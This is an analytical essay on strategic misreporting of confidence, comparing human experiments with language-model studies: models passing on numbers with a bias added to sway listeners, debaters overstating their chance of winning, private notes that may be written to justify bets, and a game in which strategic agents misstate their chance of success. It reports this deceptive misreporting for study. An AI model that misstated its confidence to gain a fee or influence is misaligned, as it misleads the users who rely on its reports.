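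|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 + 0.999ω | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.035 + 0.994ω | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.077 + 0.968ω | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.130 + 0.904ω | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The models therefore passed on the number with their bias added, instead of being vague, as a sender should be according to the theory. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover nearly all the information, but one who took the messages at face value would do roughly what the sender wanted. People may well take such messages at face value. In the Amsterdam experiment, rivals mostly just compared the sender's number with their own, without allowing for inflation or deflation.

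This is in one respect unusually clear evidence of misreporting, because the researchers supplied ω instead of having to infer it, and the gap between message and truth appeared only when the payoff rewarded it. But the models may have just worked out the sender's ideal action, ω + b, from the payoff rule and stated it, without considering the listener. In a separate comprehension test, models had to give the ideal actions of both sides. Claude passed 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama once, so Llama's messages are weak evidence about strategy.

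Stressing honesty instead of payoff made almost no difference to the information recovered. But that measure is a poor test of honesty. Adding a constant to every report removes hardly any information, so a model could have stopped exaggerating under the honesty instruction without much change in its score. The benchmark also used only upward biases, so we can't tell from it whether the models would understate when doing so would raise their payoff. And the models were reporting a number they had been given, which is easier than judging their own chance of being right.

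### An audience with no decision to make

People sometimes exaggerate even when the audience can do nothing for them. In *Image and Misreporting*, Ewers and Zimmermann (2012) gave 143 participants in Bonn a 20-question quiz, then paid them €5 if they correctly said whether they had done better or worse than the average of an earlier group. In one version, their answer stayed private. In another, participants knew they would have to stand up, give their name and announce it to the room.

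The share of people who said they were better than average rose from 48% in private to 68% before an audience. The difference came mainly from people who had done badly. Among those with fewer than 13 correct answers, the share rose from 27% to 57%, while among those with more than 15 it barely changed, from 69% to 72%. This pattern would be expected if people who privately thought they were below average said the opposite in public. The samples were small, with 47 people in private and 48 before an audience. The simplest test of the overall difference gives p = 0.06, and regressions give p-values just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

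The Amsterdam experiment had a similar condition, in which a rival saw the sender's number but had no choice to make. Male senders in that condition stated only 3 points more than the baseline, which was not a significant difference. The result may differ from Bonn's because the Amsterdam senders were anonymous, whereas the people in Bonn spoke under their own names.

In Bonn, after the public announcements, 56% of participants thought the others had overstated their performance, compared with 26% in the private version. Ewers and Zimmermann also considered the opposite motive, a wish to look modest. In their model, reversing the sign of the term for the value of a good image turns overstatement into understatement. To test for this motive, they ran a third version in which the experimenter publicly announced whether each self-assessment was correct, which left little to gain from overstating.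 Participants as a whole did not understate their performance in this version, although some low scorers may have.

### When the sender comes to believe it

The competitive debaters' beliefs shifted toward the side they had to argue. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar shift in people's beliefs about their own performance. Their 600 online participants took a 30-question quiz. They then estimated their own score, with payment for accuracy, and wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well. Half made the estimate first and half wrote the essay first, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. If those who wrote the essay first had deceived themselves rather than only bluffed, they should have given higher estimates than the other half, even when paid for accuracy.

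Writing the essay first slightly raised participants' estimates of their own performance. The two groups had almost the same real scores, but the essay-first group estimated 0.65 more correct answers (p = 0.045). They also believed they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the group that estimated first. The most accurate estimates earned payment, and such a contest can itself distort reports, but both groups faced the same rule.

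Some participants could choose ten of their answers to check before starting either task. Online, 80% of the answers chosen by those about to write the essay were correct, against 67% for those about to estimate their score. This gap is weak evidence that the essay group was looking for good news, because it came mostly from the estimating group checking questions they found hard, which is sensible when accuracy is rewarded. A laboratory repeat with 100 students gave better evidence, as the essay group's chosen answers were correct about 12 percentage points more often than their answers overall. The students' estimates of their scores again differed in the expected direction, but not significantly.

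People's beliefs can shift before they try to persuade anyone, as the debaters' did. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two members of the debating study's team, describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people bet on their own results in an intelligence test. Those who knew they could later earn money by persuading others were more confident. Schwardmann and colleagues put the rise at 6 percentage points among 688 participants, or 0.31 standard deviations. They compare this with 0.11 standard deviations in the online essay experiment, 0.26 for the debaters' beliefs about facts, and 0.23 for their beliefs about their side's chances.

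The debating study offers some evidence on how this happens. Debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and their beliefs partly followed from the arguments they had collected. This doesn't require a wish to deceive anyone. A language model that has just written a page of arguments for one side might raise its estimate for the same reason, even with no reward for seeming confident. More experienced and more successful debaters shifted less on the facts but just as much on their side's chances of winning.

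### Hiding confidence by waiting

People can also misrepresent their confidence without stating a number. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025), Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman had 55 pairs of students judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. On each trial, one player had much better evidence than the other. The two talked, then wrote down their answers separately. Each player earned 30 points if both were right, but a player who was the only one right earned 60, so the better-informed player gained if the partner was wrong.

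Earlier experiments by Pulford and others found that in cooperative tasks, the better-informed person tends to suggest an answer first and the partner tends to follow. In the competitive game, the better-informed players spoke first and truthfully on 63% of trials, opened with a lie on 6%, and let the partner speak first on 31%. Pulford and colleagues interpret the waiting as a deceptive sign of low confidence. But players' private confidence averaged 87 out of 100 when they had the better evidence and 73 when they didn't.

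The payoffs make this interpretation less certain, because waiting by itself gained players almost nothing. Those who waited and then gave the right answer averaged 36.7 points, compared with 36.0 for those who gave it at once. Players who lied scored much higher, averaging 52.1 if they waited first and 54.2 if they lied throughout. The study also had no cooperative version for comparison, and some of the waiting may have been ordinary conversation. Still, hiding a confidence number from an opponent won't hide everything if the two can talk.

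When honest players gave the right answer immediately, their partners still chose the other shape on about 20% of trials. Partners who know they have reason to be suspicious may discount true confidence as well as false confidence.

### Telling strategy from a changed belief

An experimenter who suspects strategic misreporting can test for it by reversing the incentive while keeping the questions the same. Habitual overconfidence, or a prompt that merely sounds competitive, raises the stated number whether the sender benefits from deterring an opponent or luring one in. A strategic sender raises the number to deter and lowers it to lure. The test also needs a comparison group whose numbers stay hidden. In Amsterdam, male senders stated 20 points more under deterrence than under luring, but male receivers, whose numbers nobody could see, also differed by 11 points, so about 9 points can be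 attributed to the numbers being visible.

A reversal shows that the payoff changed the report, but it may have changed the belief too. Someone who benefits from looking weak could dwell on past mistakes and sincerely lose confidence. To check, the experimenter can tell the sender which impression will be rewarded, then ask for a private estimate and pay for accuracy. If the private estimate matches the one given with nothing at stake, the public number was strategic. If the private estimate has also shifted, motivated belief becomes more likely, though one-sided preparation could have the same effect.

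The private question should not repeat the public one, because people may stick to a number to stay consistent. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this by never asking a debater the same factual question twice. The problem could be worse for a language model, which may still have its earlier answer in its context.

Testing for misreporting in only one direction can also miss the effect. The women in Amsterdam showed no significant response when inflating their numbers was to their advantage, so an experiment on deterrence alone would have suggested that they did not adjust their numbers strategically.

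## The debate experiment with private and public bets

In the human experiments, whether an audience could see the number mattered mostly when the audience could act on it. Prasad and Nguyen made a related comparison with language models. They used debates in which the opponent either could or could not see the debater's bet on its own victory.

Ten models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech the debater bet between 0 and 100 and explained the bet in a note that its opponent never saw. There were 60 debates in each of four conditions.

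In the cross-model condition, two different models debated each other. In the other three conditions, each model debated a copy of itself once on every motion and was told that its opponent was equally capable. One of these conditions also told the debater that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and another made the bets public. The table gives the average bets.

| Condition | Who saw the bets | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
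|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | Only the bettor | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Self-debate | Only the bettor | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Self-debate, told 50% | Only the bettor | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| Self-debate, public bets | Both debaters | 63.5 | 74.2 |

The two sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time. When a debater made its opening bet, it knew the motion, its side and its own speech, but nothing of its opponent's case. It had also read the opponent's opening speech before the second bet, and the opponent's rebuttal before the third. It never read the opponent's closing speech. In the public condition, a debater making its opening bet knew that the opponent would see the number, but it could not see the opponent's bet, which did not exist yet.

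### What the zero-sum test shows

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the success rate across both sides is always 50%. If the bets are read as probabilities, calibrated debaters must also average 50%. A higher average shows overstated confidence, even if no one judges the debates or knows how hard the motions are. The cross-model debaters' average bet was about 23 points too high at the opening and 33 points too high at the close.

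The rise during the debate is also an error. A debater that is ahead should raise its bet and its opponent should lower its own, so the average should stay at 50% however the debate goes. The average rose by 7 to 11 points in all four conditions.

Prasad and Nguyen also found that in 61.7% of the cross-model debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. The two numbers can't both be the true chance given all the evidence, but each can be a sound estimate given what that debater knows, so it is too strong to call this a logical impossibility, as they do.

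Suppose each debater's opening speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each debater can judge only its own speech. A strong speech beats a weak one 90% of the time, and when the speeches are equally good, each debater has a 50% chance of winning. A debater with a strong speech therefore has a 70% chance of winning, the average of 50% and 90%, and one with a weak speech has a 30% chance. In a quarter of debates both speeches are strong, and both debaters correctly report 70% confidence. In another quarter both speeches are weak, and both debaters correctly report 30%. The average confidence over all debates is 50%.

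Calibration limits how often both debaters can claim at least a 75% chance of winning. If debaters are calibrated, at least three quarters of such claims come true. When both sides make one, only half come true, because one side must lose. The average can reach three quarters only if there are also debates in which just one side is that confident. Even if that side always won, there would have to be at least two such debates for each one in which both sides were confident. Calibrated debaters could therefore both claim 75% or more in at most a third of debates. The observed share was nearly twice that, which is good evidence of overconfidence, even though two calibrated debaters could both be this confident in any single debate.

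A debater may also have good reason to give a figure other than 50% against its own copy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that debating models had higher Elo ratings, a measure of strength based on wins and losses, when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs. Two copies of a model presumably have the same prior beliefs, so the copy defending the side they favour may have a better than even chance of winning, and the other copy a worse one. The zero-sum test still works, because the two chances average 50%, but the sentence about an exactly 50% chance could be wrong for a particular debater.

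Like any comparison of stated confidence with success rates, the zero-sum test can't show whether the debaters are overconfident or just report more confidence than they have. They may have bet strategically, since under one reading of the token rules, a debater only slightly more than 50% confident of winning should bet the maximum.

### Public and private bets

If the models had been bluffing, they should have bet higher when their bets were public. The opening bets give the cleanest comparison because neither side had yet seen the other's speech or bet. They averaged 64.1 when private and 63.5 when public, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.708). Bets rose by about 11 points during the debate in both conditions. These results suggest that visibility made little or no difference, though 60 debates per condition may be too few to detect a shift of a few points.

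The two conditions may have differed in more than whether the bets were visible. In the main text, Prasad and Nguyen label the public condition "implied 50%", meaning that debaters knew they faced an equal and had to work out the odds. But the prompt for public bets in the appendix states that the chance is exactly 50%.

If the appendix shows the prompt the debaters received, the right comparison for the public bets is the private condition with the same sentence, not the plain self-debates. The average opening bet in that private condition was 50.0, so making the bets public would have raised them by 13.5 points, far more than chance would explain. That would look like strategic inflation, because the debaters would have accepted the stated odds in private but claimed better ones when their opponent could see the bets.

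Prasad and Nguyen posted three versions of the paper between 25 May and 9 June 2025, and the discrepancy remains in the last one. The prompts sent to the models would resolve it. Without them, the best evidence is the averages for each model.

| Model | Private bets | Private bets, told 50% | Public bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
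| DeepSeek Chat | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 76.7 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.3 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini | 70.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 62.1 | 43.3 | 64.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.8 | 50.4 | 71.7 |

For all of the ten models except Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average public bet is closer to the plain private average than to the private average after models were told their chance was 50%. The typical distance is 3.6 points from the plain private average and 13.8 from the other. The contrast is especially clear for o3-mini, which bet exactly 50 at every opening when told its chance was 50%, but averaged 72.1 with public bets, close to its plain private average of 70.0.

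If the public prompt did contain the sentence, making the bets public must have brought most models back to roughly the numbers they would have given without it. That could happen if the models ignored the stated odds once they had an audience. But models that were deliberately bluffing would have no particular reason to settle on their usual numbers. More likely, the debaters never saw the sentence and the appendix contains the wrong text. In that case, the original comparison holds, and making the bets public had little or no effect.

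The table also shows that the overall averages hide differences between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was underconfident in all three kinds of self-debate. Among debaters told their odds, the average bet was 50.0, but model averages ranged from 36.3 to 57.1, so telling models their odds did not make all of them state the right number. Public bets ranged from 8.7 points lower than private bets for Gemini to 5.8 points higher for GPT-4o mini. With twelve opening bets per model in each condition, differences of this size may well be noise, but the overall average would also hide it if some models overstated their confidence for an audience and others understated it.

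Rerunning the public and private self-debates, once with the sentence in both prompts and once with it in neither, would remove the ambiguity. At the original size, that would take 240 debates, as many as the whole study.

### What a public bet could gain

Even if the main text is right, the result is weak evidence about whether models would bluff when bluffing could benefit them. A jury of AI models judged the cross-model debates, but the researchers removed the bets from the transcripts before the jury read them. No one judged the self-debates, including those with public bets. A high public bet therefore could not win a verdict. The opponent also could not drop out in response, as rivals could in the Amsterdam experiment.

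The one remaining benefit would have been to make the opponent argue less well, which is conceivable. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal-reasoning questions until they agreed on an answer, and both tended to find more confident arguments more persuasive. It is unclear whether the models were reacting to the confidence score or the more confident arguments were better. In any case, a policy debater has to keep defending its assigned side, so it can't concede even if the other side's confidence sways it.

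The lack of a difference between private and public bets is therefore what we would expect from either an honest debater or a strategic one with nothing to gain. The male senders in Amsterdam likewise barely raised their numbers when their rivals had no choice to make. A debater in the public condition may have wrongly assumed that a judge would see its bet, but Prasad and Nguyen did not vary what debaters believed about the judge.

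There is some evidence that models adapt to an audience whose preferences they know. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models could choose which position to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's prior belief, the model often chose a position it didn't believe. Models rarely did so without a description of the judge. This result is about the choice of position, not stated confidence, but it suggests that an audience influences models more when they know what would please that audience.

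The zero-sum test has the advantage of not depending on the jury, because AI judges can be erratic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the order of the arguments could reverse the effect of a debate. One group of judges running on Google's Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before the debate. Afterwards it was right 94.8% of the time if the argument for the correct statement came first, and 29.3% of the time if it came second. If Prasad and Nguyen had used verdicts to measure overconfidence, their results would have mixed judging errors like these with the debaters' own errors.

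### Explanations that need no strategy

If publicity made no difference, one possible reason the private bets were so far above 50% is ownership bias, a tendency to overrate text because one has written it. The design gave this bias ample opportunity to operate, because at every bet the debater had read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's (one against none, then two against one, then three against two). A debater that judged only by the speeches it had seen, without allowing for the opponent's unread reply, would overrate its chances every time. But the imbalance becomes relatively smaller as the debate goes on, while confidence grows, so it can't explain the rise by itself.

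The self-debates narrow down the kind of ownership bias involved. When models debated a copy of themselves, their average opening bet was still 14 points too high. A preference for their own writing style can't be the main cause there, because the copy's speeches had the same style, so style gave little reason to favour either side. They may instead have preferred the case they had just argued. The excess was larger against other models, at 23 points. A preference for their own style could have contributed to that difference, but so could a belief that they were better than most opponents, or the absence of any statement that the two sides were equal.

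Studies in which the debaters do not compete also find that models stay confident when criticized. In *CRAwDAD*, where two models worked toward a shared answer, a model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident, and one that changed its answer usually became more confident. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports something similar for groups of agents that discussed whether a text supported a claim. An agent's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but only at 0.10 with whether it was right. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time.

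Confidence can also rise without an opponent. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people and chatbots estimated their performance before and after a task. People who had done badly became somewhat less overconfident afterward, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. The debaters' growing confidence may therefore be an example of a general failure to learn from poor performance.

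The bets may also have been part of a role. The prompt casts the model as a competitor in a debate, and competitors usually sound sure of themselves. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer questions as various personas, such as an expert or a layman. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about the personas, although their accuracy stayed the same. A debater could overstate its chances for the same reason, without expecting to gain anything. A number stated in character would also be about the same whether or not the opponent could see it, which fits the results.

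An experiment could separate the effect of being assigned a debater's role from the effect of having written the speeches. It would give a fresh copy of the model the debate so far, tell it that it is one of the debaters, and ask for its bet. If the copy, which wrote none of the speeches, bet as high as the original debater, the role would be the likelier cause. If its bets averaged 50%, the cause would probably be having written the speeches. Prasad and Nguyen did not include this condition, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

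Motivated belief is also possible, since the models had already argued for one side when they first bet. Debaters who were told the odds had also just written a one-sided speech, yet their opening bets averaged 50.0, which is some evidence against a strong effect. But they may have been repeating the number in the prompt.

### What lowered the bets

Stating the odds was the most effective intervention. It lowered the average opening bet in self-debates by 14 points and the average closing bet by 18, but average confidence still rose from 50.0 to 57.1 over the debate. It also works only when someone knows the odds, which is rare outside debates between copies of the same model.

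Prasad and Nguyen also tested a "red-team" prompt, which told debaters to think about why their opponent might win as well as why they would. Average confidence then rose by 3.05 points between the opening and the closing, much less than in any of the four main conditions. This would make sense if debaters normally become more confident because they collect reasons for their own side and neglect the other's. But the instruction also suggests that a more modest answer is wanted, so a debater could have lowered its stated confidence without changing its estimate. Confidence can also rise less and still be too high. If two equal debaters each went from 65% to 68%, both would end 18 points above their actual 50% chance of winning.

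Prasad and Nguyen cite an average confidence of 65% for human debaters, which is 15 points too high by the zero-sum test. The models' opening bets were 8 points above this human average in cross-model debates and about equal to it in self-debates. Cross-model debates are the closer match, because human debaters don't face copies of themselves. Overconfidence therefore isn't unique to models, though in cross-model debates their excess at the opening was about 50% larger than people's.

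### Whether newer models do the same

No published work appears to repeat the experiment with models released in 2026. All ten original models are now far behind the best available, and calibration has changed enough since then that newer models may bet at different levels. Claude Opus 5, for example, usually underestimated its own scores on coding tasks. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes excessive caution in forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 and other AI agents, and suggests that training against overconfidence may be the reason. A model with that tendency might start a debate by putting its chance of winning at 50% or lower.

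Other recent work shows that some models still fail to adjust their confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of one group of Gemma judges fell from 61.5% before a debate to 28.4% after it, while their average confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3. The judges had no side to defend and no opponent to impress, so the result supports poor updating as an explanation for high confidence, but it can't show how a current frontier model would bet on its own victory.

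## Comparing the number with the model's private reasoning

Averages can hide bluffing by some debaters, but each bet can be checked against the debater's private notes. For example, a debater that bets 80 may have written, where its opponent can't see it, that its chances are about 60%. Prasad and Nguyen had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare the bets with the notes. It extracted the confidence expressed in each note, as a number if there was one, and labelled the bet as too high, too low or aligned with that confidence. It also rated the size of any gap and flagged strategic reasoning about the bet.

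The method uses the confidence in the note as a substitute for the belief q. If that confidence is close to q, a bet above it is inflated, and this can be judged without knowing who won the debate. The method fails if the debater also exaggerates in the note, or picks the bet first and writes the note to justify it. Prasad and Nguyen do not state whether the note or the bet came first.

### How often bets and notes disagreed

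The table compares the self-debates with public bets and the plain self-debates with private ones.

| | Public bets | Private bets |
|---|---|---|
| Notes containing a number | about 147 | about 182 |
| Bet aligned with the number | 79.6% | 82.4% |
| Bet too high | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Bet too low | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Bet aligned, all notes | 86.2% | 86.1% |

The note counts are inferred from the percentages. A mismatch rate of 20.4% fits 30 of 147 public bets, and 17.6% fits 32 of 182 private ones.

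If debaters inflated their bets for an audience, mismatches should be more common in public. They were, by 2.8 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is larger than the difference itself:

√(0.204 × 0.796 / 147 + 0.176 × 0.824 / 182) = √(0.00110 + 0.00080) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

The gap is about 0.65 standard errors. If visibility made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points fewer mismatches in public to 11 points more. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the notes as independent when many come from the same model and some from the same debater.

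The figures therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that debaters depart from their private estimates when an opponent is watching. A study of this size would more often than not miss a true difference of less than about 8.5 points. Detecting a 2.8-point difference with 80% probability would take about 3,000 notes with numbers in each condition.

Bluffing should also produce mostly overbets, but overbets account for only 0.9 points of the 2.8-point public-private gap. The rest comes from bets that were too low. In another condition with hidden bets, the mismatch rate was 9.4%, which is 8.2 points lower than in the private self-debates. No opponent could see the bets in either condition, so something other than an audience can change the rate by more than the public-private gap.

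One result, however, suggests that debaters may have adjusted their bets a little when the opponent could see them. The labeller rated the gap between note and bet as slight for 17.0% of the public bets and 7.1% of the private ones. Taken alone, a difference this large (about 2.7 standard errors) would rarely occur by chance. But larger gaps were not more common in public, a slight gap can be in either direction, and this is only one of several comparisons that could be made with the data. The result is worth testing again, with the direction of the gap specified in advance.

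### Missing numbers and labelling errors

Each condition had 360 bets, so only about two fifths of the public bets and half of the private ones had a number in the note. For the rest, the labeller had to infer the debater's confidence from the note's wording. The percentages imply that it labelled about 90% of these bets as aligned in each condition, a higher share than for bets with a number. Vague wording is easier to reconcile with a bet than a number is, which may be why the two conditions look nearly identical when all notes are included.

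Leaving out notes without numbers could also hide bluffing, because a debater that plans to overstate its confidence has little reason to write down its real estimate first. Prasad and Nguyen also excluded bets of 10 or less, which would remove the most extreme cases of a debater pretending to be weak.

The labeller was fallible. It was one of the ten debating models, so it labelled some of its own notes. The share of bets it called aligned differs from the share for which it rated the gap as "none", so its labels were sometimes inconsistent. It also worked from the mistaken instruction, described earlier, that rational bets roughly match the chance of winning.

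Suppose the labeller wrongly flagged 10% of the matching bets as mismatches and caught 70% of the real mismatches. A true mismatch rate of m would appear as 0.10 + 0.60m, so the observed 17.6% and 20.4% would correspond to true rates of about 13% and 17%. Half of the mismatches the labeller reported in the private condition would be false alarms. The true gap between the conditions would be larger than the observed one, but its standard error would grow in the same proportion, so the evidence for a gap would be no stronger.

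The choice of labeller can change the measured rate by several points, as a study of a similar task shows. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave twelve reasoning models questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. Three automated classifiers then labelled whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, the same list backed by a panel of three models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. Even the two closest rates are 4.7 points apart, more than the gap between public and private bets.

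The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The patterns and panel together counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. Young attributes the disagreement to their criteria, since the patterns and panel required only a mention of the hint, while Claude required signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. A labeller that flags strategic talk faces the same choice, because a debater may mention that its opponent will see the bet even when this doesn't affect the number.

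### Two notes that mention a motive

Prasad and Nguyen quote two notes as examples of strategic reasoning. In one, the debater bets above 50 to "show how confident I am". In the other, mentioned earlier, a debater expects its copy to bet high and decides to bet the maximum for the payout.

The first debater meant its bet as a signal to someone, but the bet was not necessarily inflated, because a debater that really believes it will probably win may also want to show it. The quoted words would be evidence of inflation if the same debater had privately put its chances lower than its bet. Prasad and Nguyen do not specify whether the opponent could see this bet. If it was hidden, the debater may have misunderstood the rules, been playing the part of a competitor, or had the researchers in mind as its audience.

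The second debater reasons about what a winning bet pays, which is the same whether or not the opponent sees the number. This could well be strategic misreporting, since the debater chooses its number for the payoff. But this reasoning would raise public and private bets equally, so comparing the two conditions can't detect it. It may also explain some of the private overbets, which can't have been meant to impress the opponent.

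The two examples come from a study with 1,440 bets. They show that models sometimes write about a bet in this way, but we can't tell from them how common it is, because Prasad and Nguyen don't report how often the labeller flagged strategic talk.

### Why a stated plan counts for more than silence

Suppose that 20% of bets are strategic, that debaters reveal the plan in 10% of the notes for those bets, and that 0.5% of the notes for other bets also seem to contain such a plan. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how finding a plan can be much stronger evidence than finding none. If a bet's note seems to contain a plan, the chance that the bet is strategic rises from 20% to 83%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 18%.

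The more often models leave out what influenced them, the weaker the evidence from their silence. Researchers have studied such omissions mainly in chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drives the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt and never mentioned it. The rate of omission is uncertain. According to Young, an earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time, while he got 74.8% and 94.8% for the same model on comparable questions, using two of his own classifiers. Even at the highest of these rates, the model leaves some influences unmentioned.

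*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim by interrupting two models partway through their reasoning and making them answer at once. On questions that mostly required recall, the models could often give their final answer long before another model could predict it from the same written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer and its written reasoning developed together. A debater can choose a bet without working anything out in writing, so its note is probably more like the reasoning on the recall questions.

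The notes also differ from chains of thought because debaters wrote them as part of their reply. Some debaters, such as o3-mini and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models that think at length before replying. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work suggesting that this internal reasoning may be more faithful than the output a user sees. A plan to bluff could therefore appear in the reasoning but not in the note.

A stated plan can mislead too, because a model can give a reason that played no part in its choice. A debater playing a tough competitor might write about intimidating its opponent and then bet what it would have bet anyway. Plans are more convincing when they change with the rules of the game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet privately explained a peaceful first move as a way "to signal cooperation" in a game with no announced end. When the game instead had a known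 end, the agents took it into account in their private reasoning.

### Notes written to fit the bet

A note that matches the bet may have been written to justify it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning that can be applied to a note and a bet. The note is sufficient if it determines the bet, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the bet, and necessary if changing the note would change the bet. The labeller's comparison provides evidence only about sufficiency. If a debater bets 75 to intimidate its opponent and then writes that it has a 75% chance of winning, the labeller would classify the note and bet as aligned, even though the note is neither complete nor necessary.

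Agreement between the note and the bet therefore doesn't independently confirm either one. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) points out that a model's stated confidence and its written rationale both come from the model under test, so both need checking against outside evidence. The note and the bet can also both be wrong without any strategic misreporting. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in tests of reasoning models, stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Having to stand by its side could raise both the number in a debater's note and its bet.

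Having the model write the note first prevents the simplest kind of after-the-fact justification. The agents in *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) had to fill in a private scratchpad before deciding whether to share information, and a reply that broke the required format ended the episode. But a note written first can influence the number that follows. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that adding or suppressing confident phrases in a model's reasoning changed its confidence, and that the length of the reasoning did not explain the change. A debater might bet higher just because its note starts in a combative tone. The model in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) always gave its reasoning before its confidence, and the paper acknowledges that the two may therefore not be independent.

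Asking for the private estimate in a separate exchange avoids some of this. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents discussed a question in a chatroom while an attacker promoted a false claim. After each round, every agent answered the question again in a call that was never posted to the chat. Because these private answers came between rounds, they didn't capture what an agent thought as it spoke. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing the first speaker's message in a round with its private answer just before the round, and the last speaker's message with its private answer just after.

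In a debate, the question a model answers privately should use the same scale and wording as its bet. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in several formats and found a correlation of only 0.126 between two of them. Some of the models tested were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent across formats. Still, a percentage in a private note and a bet in tokens could differ just because their formats differ.

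Researchers can also test a note by changing the circumstance that the model gives as the main reason for its choice. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for chains of thought. If the first debater bet high to show its confidence, its bet should fall when it is told that nobody will see the number. If the second debater bet high to win more, its bet should stay high when hidden and fall only when a larger winning bet no longer earns more. If neither change lowers a debater's bet, its stated motive probably had little to do with its choice. Arghal and colleagues tell the model its true chance of success, so they know what an honest report would be without relying on notes.

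## Telling the model its true chance of success

In Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game experiment, a model learns whether its chance of completing a task is 85% or 15%, then reports one of those two numbers to a user. If it learns that its chance is 15% and reports 85%, it can't have misjudged its own ability.

### The rules

The user has a task worth 1.00 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, leaving her with 0.50. Or she can pay an AI agent 0.10 to try, which leaves her, on average, with the agent's chance of success minus 0.10. Delegating is therefore better whenever that chance is above 60%. This is true of an easy task, where an 85% chance leaves her with 0.75 on average, but not of a hard one, where a 15% chance leaves her with 0.05.

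Only the agent is told whether a task is easy or hard. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. If she delegates, the agent earns a fee of 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. If she does the task herself, the agent earns nothing and she never learns how it would have done.

The game has two rounds. The agent gives weight δ to the first round's fee and 1 − δ to the second's, so a high δ means it cares mostly about the present. The user is unsure whether the agent is honest or strategic, and how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. An able agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time and a less able one 20% of the time. The user's beliefs about honesty and ability are the agent's reputation, and she updates them by Bayes' rule after every report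 and every outcome she sees.

### Why honesty unravels

Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. She also expects even strategic agents to tell the truth. If a strategic agent gets a hard task and reports low confidence, it earns nothing this round. Her estimate of the chance that it is able also falls from 50% to 20%, because less able agents get hard tasks more often.

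If the agent reports high confidence instead, it earns the fee and her estimate rises to 80%. The agent will probably fail, but she will put the failure down to bad luck, because she thinks agents report high confidence only on easy tasks, and easy tasks also fail 15% of the time. Lying earns a fee now and a better reputation later, so strategic agents will lie, contrary to what she expected.

Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, whatever the user believes at the start. The proof for the first round assumes that the two sides don't end up in one second-round equilibrium when another would be better for both.

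### What a failed bluff costs

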